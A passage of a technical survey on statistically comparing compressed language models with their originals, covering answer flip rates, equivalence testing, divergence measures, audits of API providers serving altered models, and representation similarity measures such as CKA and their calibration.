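Singh looked for the same cancellation in public evaluation records. The collection has 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. The models range from 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. The median flip rate was 12.0%, about five times the median accuracy difference of 2.2 points.

The two models had exactly equal accuracy in 145 of the comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different items right. The median flip rate among the 145 was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, a geography test of 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

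The ratio of five may reflect the length of the tests rather than a fixed property of compression. If each flip is equally likely to go either way, the typical accuracy difference shrinks as the test gets longer, while the flip rate stays the same. With a flip rate of 12%, a typical difference is 2.2 points on a test of about 110 items and 0.2 points on all 14,042 questions of MMLU. Most of Singh's comparisons cover a single MMLU subject, so test length alone could produce a ratio near five. Exact ties are also more likely on short tests. The comparisons still show that large numbers of flips are normal when accuracies are close.

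In the published records, newer compression changed fewer answers. The median flip rate was 13.7% for volunteers' quantized copies of models from around 2023 and 4.8% for one company's more recent releases. People chose to publish these records, so they don't show how quantization behaves on average.

Two compressed versions of the same model can be harder to tell apart by score than a compressed model and its original. Singh compared GPTQ with AWQ on four models and two benchmarks, using the same calibration text for both methods in each comparison. The median ratio of flips to accuracy difference was 12.7. In five of the eight model-benchmark pairs, which method scored higher depended on the calibration sample. For the model in the table above, GPTQ led by 2.2 points with one sample and trailed by 2.3 with another.

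### Failing to find a difference

The standard statistical test for a table like this is McNemar's test, which uses only the flips. If neither model is more accurate, each flip is as likely to go one way as the other, so a large enough imbalance is evidence that one model is more accurate. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes a one-sided version that tests only for degradation. Because the test leaves out items on which the models agree, it can detect small losses that comparing two separate accuracies would miss.

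A test may find no difference between two models because it has too few items. Suppose a compressed model and its original answer the same 100 items, and 9 answers change from right to wrong while 8 change from wrong to right. The split is nearly even, so McNemar's test finds no significant difference. But the 90% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 7.8 points to a gain of 5.8, so the data are compatible with no change and also with a serious loss. With few enough items, a tester could get a nonsignificant result for almost any pair of models.

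To support a claim of equivalence, the tester has to reverse the burden of proof. The usual method is two one-sided tests, or TOST:

1. Before running the evaluation, declare an equivalence margin m, the largest difference in accuracy that still counts as equivalent.
2. Test the hypothesis that the new model is worse by m or more.
3. Test the hypothesis that it is better by m or more.
4. Claim equivalence only if the data reject both hypotheses, usually at the 5% level.

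This amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −m and +m. A small evaluation has a wide interval, so it now fails where it would previously have passed by default. The margin must be based on how the model will be used. A team that can tolerate a loss of 2 points should set that margin before seeing the results, because a team that has already seen a difference of 1.4 points can always choose a margin of 1.5.

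### How many items the test needs

Each item adds −1, 0 or +1 to the difference between the two models' scores. If their true accuracies are equal, the variance of that contribution is just the flip rate p, so the standard error of the accuracy difference over n items is √(p/n). Singh computes the number of items needed as

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × p / m².

The 1.645 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of passing when the models are equally accurate. For the GSM8K comparison, p is 0.1766, and a margin of 2 points makes m 0.02. The formula then gives 6.18 × 0.1766 / 0.0004, or 2,730 items, but the evaluation used only 1,000.

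The figure of 2,730 items is too low to give the intended 80% chance of certification. It gives each one-sided test an 80% chance of passing, but certification requires both to pass, which has only about a 60% chance. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 corrects this and raises the requirement to about 3,780 items.

Both numbers assume that the true difference is zero. If it is 0.58 points, m in the formula becomes 0.02 − 0.0058, and the requirement rises to about 5,400 items. The GSM8K test set has 1,319. For a single pair of models with this flip rate, 1,000 items could not establish equivalence whatever the outcome, because the 90% interval would extend 2.2 points on either side of the observed difference, which is more than the 2-point margin. The two versions may still be equally accurate, but the evaluation can't show that they are.

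Halving the margin quadruples the number of items required. At the median flip rate for MMLU, Singh's formula gives 962 items for a margin of 3 points, 2,164 for 2 points and 8,656 for 1 point. Treating the results as unrelated samples, even though both models answered the same questions, would raise the 2-point figure to 7,727.

The requirement depends on the flip rate, so a tester needs an estimate of that rate for the benchmark being used. Singh reports flip rates of 14.0% for MMLU and 4.8% for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and concludes that a harder benchmark doesn't necessarily need more items. Dutta and colleagues found that harder tasks generally had more flips. Singh's counts of comparisons per benchmark add up only if every MMLU comparison comes from the older, rougher copies and every GPQA comparison from the newer releases. GPQA's lower flip rate may therefore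 reflect better quantization, in which case the two results may not conflict. It is safest to measure the flip rate on the two models being compared.

### The audit of equivalence claims

Singh also collected 17 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, from papers on compression methods, official model descriptions and vendors' documentation. One turned out not to meet the criteria for inclusion. Of the other 16:

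- none had declared a numerical margin in advance;
- none released item-by-item results for the tasks that the claim was about, though three released them for other tasks;
- five gave too little information for anyone to work out whether the evaluation was large enough.

Ten made the claim only in words, such as "negligible". Six gave a number, but it was always a measured result rather than a tolerance.

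The sizes of the evaluations were less of a problem. Singh could check 11 claims, using a 2-point margin and flip rates estimated from similar public comparisons, and ten of them had enough items. The other, from the paper that introduced GPTQ, had 1,838 items and needed 2,010, though a slightly lower estimate of the flip rate would have made 1,838 enough. Correcting for the need to pass both tests would raise all these requirements by about 39%, so more claims might fall short. Singh calls none of the claims false, and 16 sources are too few to describe the whole field.

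The missing item-by-item results matter most, because people outside the organisation can't compute a flip rate from two accuracies alone. For a benchmark of a few thousand items, these results would fit in a file of a few megabytes.

Passing TOST on accuracy shows only that the two accuracies are close. With enough items, the two versions of Qwen could pass at a 2-point margin even with a flip rate of 17.66%. Someone who needs the same answers should set a limit on the flip rate. For example, 10 flips in 1,000 items give a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 1.7%, which would meet a 2% limit for inputs of that kind.

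### Flips without any change to the model

Compression does not cause every flip. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the output may change when a busy server adds the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one large model received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though it always chose the most probable token. A flip rate between two models therefore needs a baseline, which the tester can get by running the original model twice.

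The baseline varies with the system. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, reran a small model that chooses among given options. None of its 2,294 decisions changed when they varied the batch size and the order of the inputs. But they used one machine and the same software throughout, and changing either could flip some decisions.

Scoring can distort a comparison more than rounding does. Singh found that changing the rule for extracting the final answer raised the same model's GSM8K accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6%. The stricter rule had rejected answers such as "$18" because of the dollar sign. The flip rate is meaningless if the two models are scored by different rules.

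### From answers to probabilities

A tester who can see two language models' next-token probabilities can compare those directly. Let p(v) be the probability that the original gives to token v, and q(v) the probability that the compressed copy gives it. KL divergence, already used above to compare classifiers, and total variation are two measures of the distance between them:

KL divergence = Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)),

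total variation = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|,

with both sums running over all tokens. Total variation is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the original gives "yes" 55%, "no" 40% and "maybe" 5%, and the copy gives them 46%, 48% and 6%, the total variation is 9% and the KL divergence about 0.016. The most probable token has also changed, from "yes" to "no".

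The top-token change rate is the share of positions where two models differ in their most likely next token. To measure it, testers feed both models the same text and compare their predictions at each position. If each model wrote its own text instead, one early difference would leave them continuing different sentences.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, asked which measure best predicts the top-token change rate. She tested 802 copies of 19 open models, altered in nine ways that included quantization, setting weights to zero and removing layers. The ratio of the top-token change rate to the average total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. So when the average total variation is 4%, usually about 4% of the top tokens have changed.

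For one model on one set of texts, the rate at which the top token changes is roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. The multiplier on that square root varies fourfold across models and texts, so there is no fixed conversion from KL divergence to the change rate.

Most of that variation comes from averaging. A small shift in the model's raw scores changes total variation in proportion to the shift, but changes KL divergence in proportion to its square. At a typical token, total variation is a little under half the square root of the KL divergence. Now take two sets of texts with the same average KL divergence of 0.01:

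- In one, every token has a divergence of 0.01. Total variation is then about 4.7% at every token, so its average is also 4.7%.
- In the other, one token in ten has a divergence of 0.1 and the rest have none. Total variation is about 15% at the affected tokens, and its average is only 1.5%.

About three times as many top tokens should change in the evenly affected texts as in the unevenly affected ones, although the reported KL divergence is the same. Maths solutions resemble the uneven case, because most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence. Ordinary prose is closer to the even case.

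KL divergence is less reliable for comparing figures from different reports when the models and texts differ. Felicio compared pairs of copies whose top-token change rates differed by at least 10%. When the copies came from different models and texts, KL divergence put them in the wrong order in 11% of pairs, and total variation did so in 1%. Within a single model and set of texts, KL divergence was wrong in only 0.2%. That fits Dutta and colleagues' earlier finding of a 0.98 rank correlation between KL divergence and flip rate on MMLU.

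### When total variation predicts changed answers

A simplified case shows why the ratio might be close to one. Suppose each position has only two candidate tokens, and let g be the gap between their raw scores. Suppose also that positions are spread evenly over the values of g, with a share ρ of positions per unit, and that compression shifts every gap by a small amount d, up or down equally often.

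- The top token changes where the gap is smaller than d and the move is towards a tie. That is half of a share ρd, or ρd/2.
- At each position the amount of probability that moves is s(1 − s)d, where s is the leading token's probability. This is largest near a tie and almost zero where the model is confident. Adding it up over all gaps also gives ρd/2.

Real models differ from this case in two ways that roughly offset each other. More positions are close to a tie than an even spread would give, which raises the ratio. Some of the probability also moves among tokens outside the top two, which lowers it.

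They are not guaranteed to offset each other. Felicio could prove only a much weaker result. If the top token changes at a position, the total variation there must be at least half the difference between the original's top two probabilities. This puts an upper limit on how often the top token changes, but the limit was typically about six times the rate she measured.

Later that year, Khan and Tiwari checked the rule on Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that reads a text and a question and assigns a probability to each of several named options. For weight rounding, the share of changed decisions divided by the total variation had a median of 0.92, close to Felicio's figure. For layer deletion, the median was 0.07. After they deleted the top eight of the model's 28 layers, total variation was 61%, but only 2.4% of decisions had changed.

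This happened because deletion made the model much less confident while mostly preserving the order of its options. If a model's probabilities go from 90%, 5% and 5% to 40%, 30% and 30%, half the probability has moved and the top option is the same. Someone who reads only the top option would hardly notice, but software that acts only when the model is 80% sure would stop acting.

Felicio's nine alterations also included layer removal, and she did not find a breakdown on this scale. She used text generators, while Laya is a different kind of network, so we can safely conclude only that the rule can fail when removing layers. The rule also held less well for rounding when Khan and Tiwari gave Laya public exam questions unlike its training data. The ratio there was 1.83, meaning nearly twice as many decisions changed as expected from total variation.

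A tester who can run both models should therefore count the changes directly. Total variation is mainly useful for interpreting someone else's report, or when the models sample their tokens. With sampling, it equals the lowest rate at which the two models can draw different tokens, which they reach when they share their random numbers in the best possible way.

None of these figures measures how much harm a change does. Felicio compared two ways of setting weights to zero in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. Both had the same KL divergence on GSM8K and nearly the same top-token change rate, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

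### Testing from samples of text

Many users can't see a model's probabilities or weights, only the text that a company's server returns for their prompts. They may want to know whether the server is running the model it advertises. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample testing problem. The tester collects completions from the server and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests the hypothesis that both sets come from the same distribution.

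Their preferred version works like this:

1. Choose about 25 prompts and collect an average of 10 completions per prompt from each source, with random sampling switched on.
2. For every two completions of the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same token.
3. Add the average count within the trusted sample to the average within the server's sample, then subtract twice the average count between the two samples. The result estimates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero if the distributions are equal.
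4. Shuffle the completions between the two sources many times and recompute the distance. If the real one is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, reject the hypothesis that the sources are the same.

In simulations with quantized and watermarked models, this test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar per audit. They rejected equality with the official weights for 11 services, one of which differed from those weights about as much as Llama 3 8B differs from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

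A rejection is evidence that the distributions differ, not that the server's model is worse. It also doesn't identify the cause, since a provider may have quantized the model, changed a sampling setting or replaced the model.

Failing to reject equality is weaker evidence than rejecting it because, as with McNemar's test, a sample that is too small can miss a real difference. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, measured how often the test misses a substitution by setting up servers that ran a different model from the one they advertised. The test accepted the substitute in 18.67% of trials. They also audited unofficial resellers of well-known models. One reseller's version of Gemini 2.5 Pro passed on competition maths problems but failed on GPQA, so even a correct pass applies only to the prompts tested.

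This version of the test also cannot detect differences in how words combine, however much data it uses, because it compares completions position by position. Suppose one model writes "red car" half the time and "blue bus" the other half, while another writes "red bus" and "blue car" equally often. Each word appears at each position equally often in both models, so the distance is exactly zero, even though the models never write the same phrase. Other ways of comparing completions would eventually detect this difference, but they need far more samples.

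A pass would mean more if the tester set a largest acceptable distance and showed that the true distance was below it, as TOST does for accuracy. The tester would also have to justify that limit, because a distance between sets of completions has no obvious meaning to a user.

A much stricter check is possible if the provider cooperates. Karvonen and colleagues have the provider and the tester use the same random seed, so both should draw the same token at nearly every position. In their tests, more than 98% of tokens matched when the provider was honest, and 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly. The tester needs a trusted copy of the weights, which rules out most closed models.

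### Inputs outside the test

The flip rate on familiar inputs can be a poor guide to the rate on unfamiliar ones. Rounding Laya's weights to 4 bits changed 4.3% of its decisions on questions of the kind it had trained on and 21.4% on the unfamiliar public exam questions. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic changed 0.2% of decisions on the familiar questions and 2.2% on the unfamiliar ones. Khan and Tiwari link this to near-ties between the model's top two options, which occurred on 4% of the familiar questions and 59% of the unfamiliar ones, where the model was right only 37% of the time.

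A tester can compute the original model's margins on any input without labels and without running the compressed copy. The tester can therefore check a sample of real traffic for near-ties before trusting a flip rate from a benchmark. This helps only with inputs that resemble the sample. A low flip rate on maths problems is no evidence that compression did not change the model's refusals, and none of these counts cover behaviour that never appears in the sample.

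Matching answers or probabilities also don't establish that two models' hidden layers match, as Braun and colleagues showed with two-layer networks. Anyone who wants to move a probe between models therefore has to compare the activations themselves.

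## Measuring the similarity of activations

Comparing activations requires two matrices computed on the same n inputs, X from a layer of one network and Y from a layer of the other. Each row holds the activations for one input, so the rows of X and Y match, but the columns are units of different networks and have no natural pairing, and one layer may have more of them than the other. The measures below handle this mismatch in different ways, and nearly all of them first subtract each column's mean. In the formulas, ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries, and Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped.

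### Measures that look for shared directions

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a classical statistical method that doesn't need the neurons to correspond. It works as follows:

1. Choose one weight per neuron in each layer, so that the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. Their correlation is ρ₁.
2. Find the next best pair of weighted sums, requiring each to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones from its own layer. This gives ρ₂.
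3. Continue until the narrower layer, with d neurons, has no directions left, and average: (ρ₁ + … + ρ_d)/d.

The result is the mean canonical correlation, the score used above for the distilled bird classifiers. Applying an invertible linear map to the activations doesn't change this score, so it gives equal weight to a direction that carries most of a layer's activity and one that carries almost only noise.

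Two variants are meant to fix this. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) first reduces each layer to its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. It keeps enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance, usually 99%, and runs CCA on those. The method was designed to compare many layers and networks quickly, and the paper used it to show that layers nearer the input reach their final form earlier in training. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, 2018) introduces projection-weighted CCA, which keeps all the correlations but takes a weighted average, Σ αᵢρᵢ. The weight αᵢ is proportional to Σⱼ |hᵢ·xⱼ|, where hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum from X and xⱼ is the column for neuron j, so directions that account for more of X count for more. The weights come from X alone, so swapping the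 two networks can change the score. With this measure, Morcos found that networks that generalise have more similar representations than networks that memorise their training data.

### Measures that compare the arrangement of inputs

The orthogonal Procrustes distance lays one representation over the other as well as a rotation or reflection allows, then measures the remaining gap:

distance = min ‖XQ − Y‖ = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖*),

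where Q ranges over all rotations and reflections and ‖·‖* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The second form needs no search, and also works for layers of different widths. If the tester first centres both matrices and scales them to size 1, the distance runs from 0 for a perfect match to about 1.41. Klabunde and colleagues note that it is a true distance metric, so if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. That helps anyone comparing a whole series of model versions.

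Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers compare brain recordings with models and have no way to pair a neuron in one with a neuron in the other. For each system, they compute how dissimilar the activations are for every pair of inputs. With n inputs, this gives two lists of n(n − 1)/2 numbers, and the RSA score is the rank correlation between them. Its invariances depend on the measure of dissimilarity. Rotating the activations doesn't change the score if the measure is Euclidean distance, but it can with another common choice, one minus the correlation between two inputs' activations.

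Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) also compares pairs of inputs, but uses dot products and keeps their sizes instead of only their ranks. The matrix XXᵀ holds the dot product of every input with every other in the first network, and YYᵀ does the same for the second. CKA multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, adds up the results and divides by the sizes of both matrices. The total in the numerator always equals ‖XᵀY‖², so

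CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) does not change when either representation is rotated, reflected or uniformly scaled. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced it to neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* as a replacement for canonical correlation analysis (CCA). If two layers have equal width and each representation is first stretched so that it varies equally in every direction, linear CKA equals the mean of the squared canonical correlations from CCA. CKA normally omits this stretching, so directions with more variance count for more.

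Kornblith and colleagues had several reasons for wanting a similarity measure that changes when a representation is stretched more in some directions than in others. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the data vary most, so this stretching changes how the network trains. Networks trained from different starting weights also had similar large principal components, which mostly determine the distances between inputs. A measure that ignores stretching can't distinguish a pair of networks that match only in those components from a pair that match only in the smallest ones.

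Mutual nearest neighbours is the most local of these measures. For each input, the tester finds the k closest other inputs in each representation and counts how many appear in both sets. The score is the average count divided by k. The score stays the same if every input keeps the same k neighbours, however much the distances change.

The measures can give very different scores even on the three photographs from the first table, whose two-neuron activations were (4, 1) for the cat, (4, 2) for the dog and (1, 1) for the truck. Every measure scores the rotated version of these activations as a perfect match. The table below gives the scores when the second neuron's activations are multiplied by ten.

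| Measure | Changes it ignores, besides shifts | Score after stretching |
|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | Any invertible linear map | 1 |
| SVCCA | Rotation, uniform scaling | 1 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | Uniform scaling | 1 |
| Procrustes distance, after scaling to size 1 | Rotation, uniform scaling | 0.77 (0 is perfect) |
| RSA with ordinary distances | Anything that keeps the distances in order | 0.50 |
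| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform scaling | 0.43 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 1 | Anything that keeps the nearest neighbours | 0.67 |

SVCCA gives a perfect score here because both components are large enough to pass the 99% cutoff. The perfect scores in the first three rows are also weaker evidence of similarity than they seem. With three inputs and two neurons, CCA gives 1 for any two arrangements whose points don't lie on a line, because a linear map and a shift can turn any triangle into any other. This is a small case of the theorem Kornblith and colleagues proved for layers with at least as many neurons as inputs.

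### Matching layers across training runs

It is hard to tell which of these scores is right because nobody knows the true similarity of two trained networks. Kornblith and colleagues found a case where part of the answer is fairly clear. If two networks differ only in their starting weights, the fourth layer of one should resemble the fourth layer of the other more than it resembles the third or the fifth. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer of the other was the corresponding one.

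CKA reliably found the corresponding layers, even between networks of different widths, while the earlier CCA-based measures did not. This is good evidence for preferring CKA for matching layers. But the test uses only the order of the scores, so a measure could pass it even if a score of 0.8 or 0.9 meant nothing on its own.

### Choices that change the score

For some pairs of models, measured similarity depends heavily on the choice of inputs. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, computed linear CKA between 64 vision models on 23 sets of images. Pairs with very high or very low average similarity scored about the same on every set, but scores for pairs in the middle of the range varied considerably. Models trained without labels had more consistent similarity scores across datasets than models trained to classify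 images or match them with text. A middling CKA score on one dataset is therefore weak evidence of what the same pair would score on another.

The number of inputs affects linear CKA and mutual nearest neighbours differently. For linear CKA, Ciernik and colleagues found that 10,000 varied images were enough to estimate the similarity of two models on ImageNet, which has over a million. The mutual nearest neighbours score doesn't settle in this way if k stays fixed, because an input's k nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a large set than in a small one. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) compared vision models with language models using k = 10. The median overlap fell from 9.1% to 0.85% as they increased the set from 256 to 16,384 images. The scores were much more stable when k grew in proportion to the set, so overlaps from different studies are comparable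 only if k is about the same fraction of the set in each.

Testers have to choose which tokens' vectors to use and how to prepare the activations. Some clip extreme values before scaling each vector to length 1. Shi and colleagues found that, with clipping, larger models in the BLOOMZ family of language models tended to be more similar to vision models at middle depth, with a rank correlation of 0.70 between size and CKA. Without clipping, the correlation was −1.00, so similarity fell as size increased. The trend in mutual nearest neighbours also reversed, from 0.84 to −0.92.

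The name of a measure may not identify the calculation. In *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024) needed 12 names to distinguish the versions of CKA in five published code packages. The versions gave widely different scores for the same pair of datasets, and no simple conversion related the scores. Some packages report an angle, for which 0 is a perfect match. Others replace the dot products with a function that emphasises small distances, or use a different statistical estimator, a choice that matters most when a layer is wide. A published CKA score is hard to interpret without these details.

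### Why unrelated representations score above zero

A CKA of 0.8 looks like strong agreement, but the standard version of linear CKA can give that score to pure noise. Suppose two layers each have d = 4,096 neurons, the tester uses n = 1,000 inputs, and every activation is an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Leaving aside the small effect of subtracting the means, the expected score follows from the entries of XXᵀ and YYᵀ:

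1. Each diagonal entry is an input's dot product with itself. It is a sum of d squares, so it is about d, or 4,096.
2. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of d products with random signs, so its typical size is only √d, or 64.
3. In the numerator of CKA, the off-diagonal products have random signs and nearly cancel. The n diagonal products are all positive and add up to about nd².
4. In the denominator, nothing cancels. The squared entries of either matrix add up to about nd² on the diagonal and n²d off it.
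5. The score is therefore about nd²/(nd² + n²d) = d/(n + d) = 4,096/5,096, or 0.80.

Accounting for the means gives the same d/(n + d). *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) quotes an approximation that comes to d/(n + d + 1) for equal widths, which also rounds to 0.80. The tester would need about 78,000 inputs to bring the score for noise down to 0.05.

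The whole score comes from the diagonals, which show only that each input resembles itself. Debiased CKA removes them and makes some further corrections, so that unrelated representations score zero on average. Murphy and colleagues compared two image classifiers with recordings of brain activity from people looking at the same pictures. Standard CKA rose steadily through the classifiers' layers, and it rose in much the same way even when the researchers shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled recordings. For the correctly ordered ones, it was slightly positive with brain scans and about zero with magnetic recordings.

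*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), treats the problem more generally. When the layer width d is small compared with the number of inputs n, the baseline CKA for unrelated representations grows roughly as d/n, so a study that uses the same inputs for small and large models will tend to give the large ones higher scores. Even if two representations share a signal that gives them a true CKA of 0.25, the measured score climbs towards 1 as the layers get wider and the number of inputs stays the same.

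Other measures have different baselines. The Procrustes score also rises with width. Mean canonical correlation is most inflated when the width is close to the number of inputs, while SVCCA and RSA scores barely change with width. For mutual nearest neighbours, the baseline is k/(n − 1) at any width, or about 1% with k = 10 neighbours and n = 1,000 inputs.

Real activations usually have a lower CKA baseline than noise of the same width, because many neurons vary together. Shi and colleagues give the exact average over all shufflings of the inputs as √(P_X P_Y)/(n − 1). P_X and P_Y are the layers' participation ratios, which measure how many directions the activations effectively use. In the random example, both ratios are about 803, and the formula gives 0.80 again. If two real layers of 4,096 neurons each used only about 50 directions, their baseline would be 0.05.

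Searching for the best match among many layers raises the baseline further. A network with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs of layers, and many studies report only the highest score, which will be above average by chance alone. For debiased CKA with 1,000 inputs, chance adds only about 0.005 if the scores are independent and roughly normal. With standard CKA, the search can inflate the score more because it can favour layers with high participation ratios, which already have higher baselines.

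### Calibrating against shuffled inputs

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any similarity measure with a known maximum. It estimates the baseline from the tester's own data by breaking the link between the two networks' inputs:

1. Compute the score for the correctly paired matrices.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that the activations for a cat in one network might be paired with those for a truck in the other, and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
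3. Put the real score and the shuffled ones in increasing order, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of the 201 scores.
4. If the real score s is at or below τ, report zero. Otherwise report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), for a measure whose maximum is 1.
5. Also report a p-value, which is the share of the 201 scores that are at least as high as the real one, counting the real one itself.

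With a threshold of 0.80, a raw CKA of 0.85 becomes 0.25, 0.90 becomes 0.50, and a perfect score of 1 stays the same.

A tester who searches for the best pair of layers has to calibrate the search as well. Each shuffle must apply to all the layers of one network at once. The tester recalculates the best score among all pairs after each shuffle and uses those best scores to set the threshold. Calibrating each pair separately and then choosing the highest result still inflates the score somewhat.

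The shuffling calculation takes about 20 milliseconds per pair of layers for linear CKA on an old graphics card. Its results closely agree with those of debiased CKA, and it also works for measures that have no debiased version. It assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. Sentences from the same document are not, so the tester should keep such groups intact when shuffling.

Calibration establishes what a score of zero means, but not how high a score must be to count as a match. Its null hypothesis is that the two representations are unrelated. A model and its quantized copy are obviously related, so rejecting that hypothesis does little to show that their representations match. Claiming a match also requires a reference point at the high end of the scale, such as the score between two versions already known to be interchangeable for the purpose at hand.

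### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known claim based on these measures is that good models come to represent the world in the same way. If that were true, high accuracy would be some evidence of a shared representation, at least among strong models. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data, for different purposes and on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Under the hypothesis, photographs and text are like those shadows, and models learn to represent the reality that produces them.

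Huh and colleagues offer three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks should narrow the options. If there is a best representation, larger models are more likely to be able to reach it. Deep networks also tend to find simple solutions, and this bias should grow with size and narrow the options further. The researchers also note that a photograph and its caption don't contain the same information, so models of the two may never match completely.

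Their evidence comes mainly from comparing mutual nearest neighbours. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a varied set of visual tasks had representations more similar to one another than those that did poorly. To compare vision with language, the researchers gave Wikipedia pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the pictures. Language models whose representations were more similar to a vision model's also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

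Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 pictures and captions. The widest layers had eight times as many dimensions as inputs, so inflation was a serious concern. The table gives the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to the vision models, before and after calibration. The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of models.

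| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs were significantly more similar than chance, but the tendency of better models to be more similar in their overall geometry mostly disappeared. Better models still matched more closely on which inputs are neighbours, and comparisons of language models with video models gave the same pattern. The distances between neighbours did not match more closely, since a version of CKA that uses only small distances showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods. This keeps most of the original evidence, which was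 about neighbours, but drops the conclusion that models are coming to share a whole geometry.

In October 2026 Shi and colleagues objected that calibration may have removed the global trend. Gröger and colleagues calibrated the best score over all pairs of layers, and the threshold for that score closely follows the layers with the highest baseline. If that baseline rises with model size faster than the raw score does, calibration can reverse a trend even though the representations haven't changed. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. In the Pythia family, where the raw score rose faster than the baseline, the correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, either in the middle or at the end of the network, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any of the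 four families they tested.

This is a strong reason to choose the layers in advance, but it doesn't restore the original claim. Two of the four families had only three model sizes each, too few for a reliable trend, and the effect of clipping in BLOOMZ shows how fragile such trends can be. The objection also doesn't easily explain the second row of the table. Debiased CKA has a baseline of zero at every layer, so if the objection is right, calibration should not have changed its trend, and in Shi and colleagues' own experiments it didn't. The two groups used different models and measured the trends differently, which may explain the conflict. It is still unclear whether global geometry is converging.

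Shi and colleagues also studied how the training method affects agreement between separate runs by training pairs of small linear networks to reproduce their inputs, each network on its own sample of data. Without a penalty on large weights, none of the 48 pairs matched on neighbours, distances or CKA, however much data they had. With the penalty, they matched reliably from about 4,000 examples upwards. This fits Braun and colleagues' finding that small weights, not good performance, determine the representation in such networks. The result carries over only partly to more realistic networks. Image classifiers trained on 250,000 pictures agreed on neighbours in all 96 pairs even without the penalty, which the researchers had not expected.

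Philosophers have questioned whether alignment between models shows that they are converging on reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models of text and images share structure, but argues that representations can't converge to the underlying reality in the Platonic account because that reality is not itself a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem, an old puzzle about what fixes the content of a mental state. If a state responds to horses and to cows on dark nights, its activity alone doesn't settle whether it represents "horse" or "horse or cow in the dark". Similarity scores built on correlations can't settle this either, because two networks could agree closely by picking up the same accidental pattern in their data.

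The level of agreement matters more than the trend for judging whether two particular models match, and it is low between vision and language models. With 256 images, Shi and colleagues found that the median pair shared fewer than one in ten of each image's ten nearest neighbours, when chance would give about 4%. With 16,384 images, the overlap was 14 times the chance level but still under 1%. But the overlap between Pythia language models that differed only in their random seed hardly changed as the set grew, so their close neighbours matched nearly as well as their distant ones.

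## What a high similarity score can miss

Calibration against shuffled inputs removes agreement due to chance. Even after calibration, two representations can have a high similarity score and still differ completely in a feature that matters, when that feature accounts for little of the variance in the activations.

Suppose two networks, X and Y, receive the same four requests, and the layer we compare has two neurons.

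| Request | Network X | Network Y |
|---|---|---|
| English, harmful | (10, 1) | (10, 1) |
| English, harmless | (10, −1) | (10, −1) |
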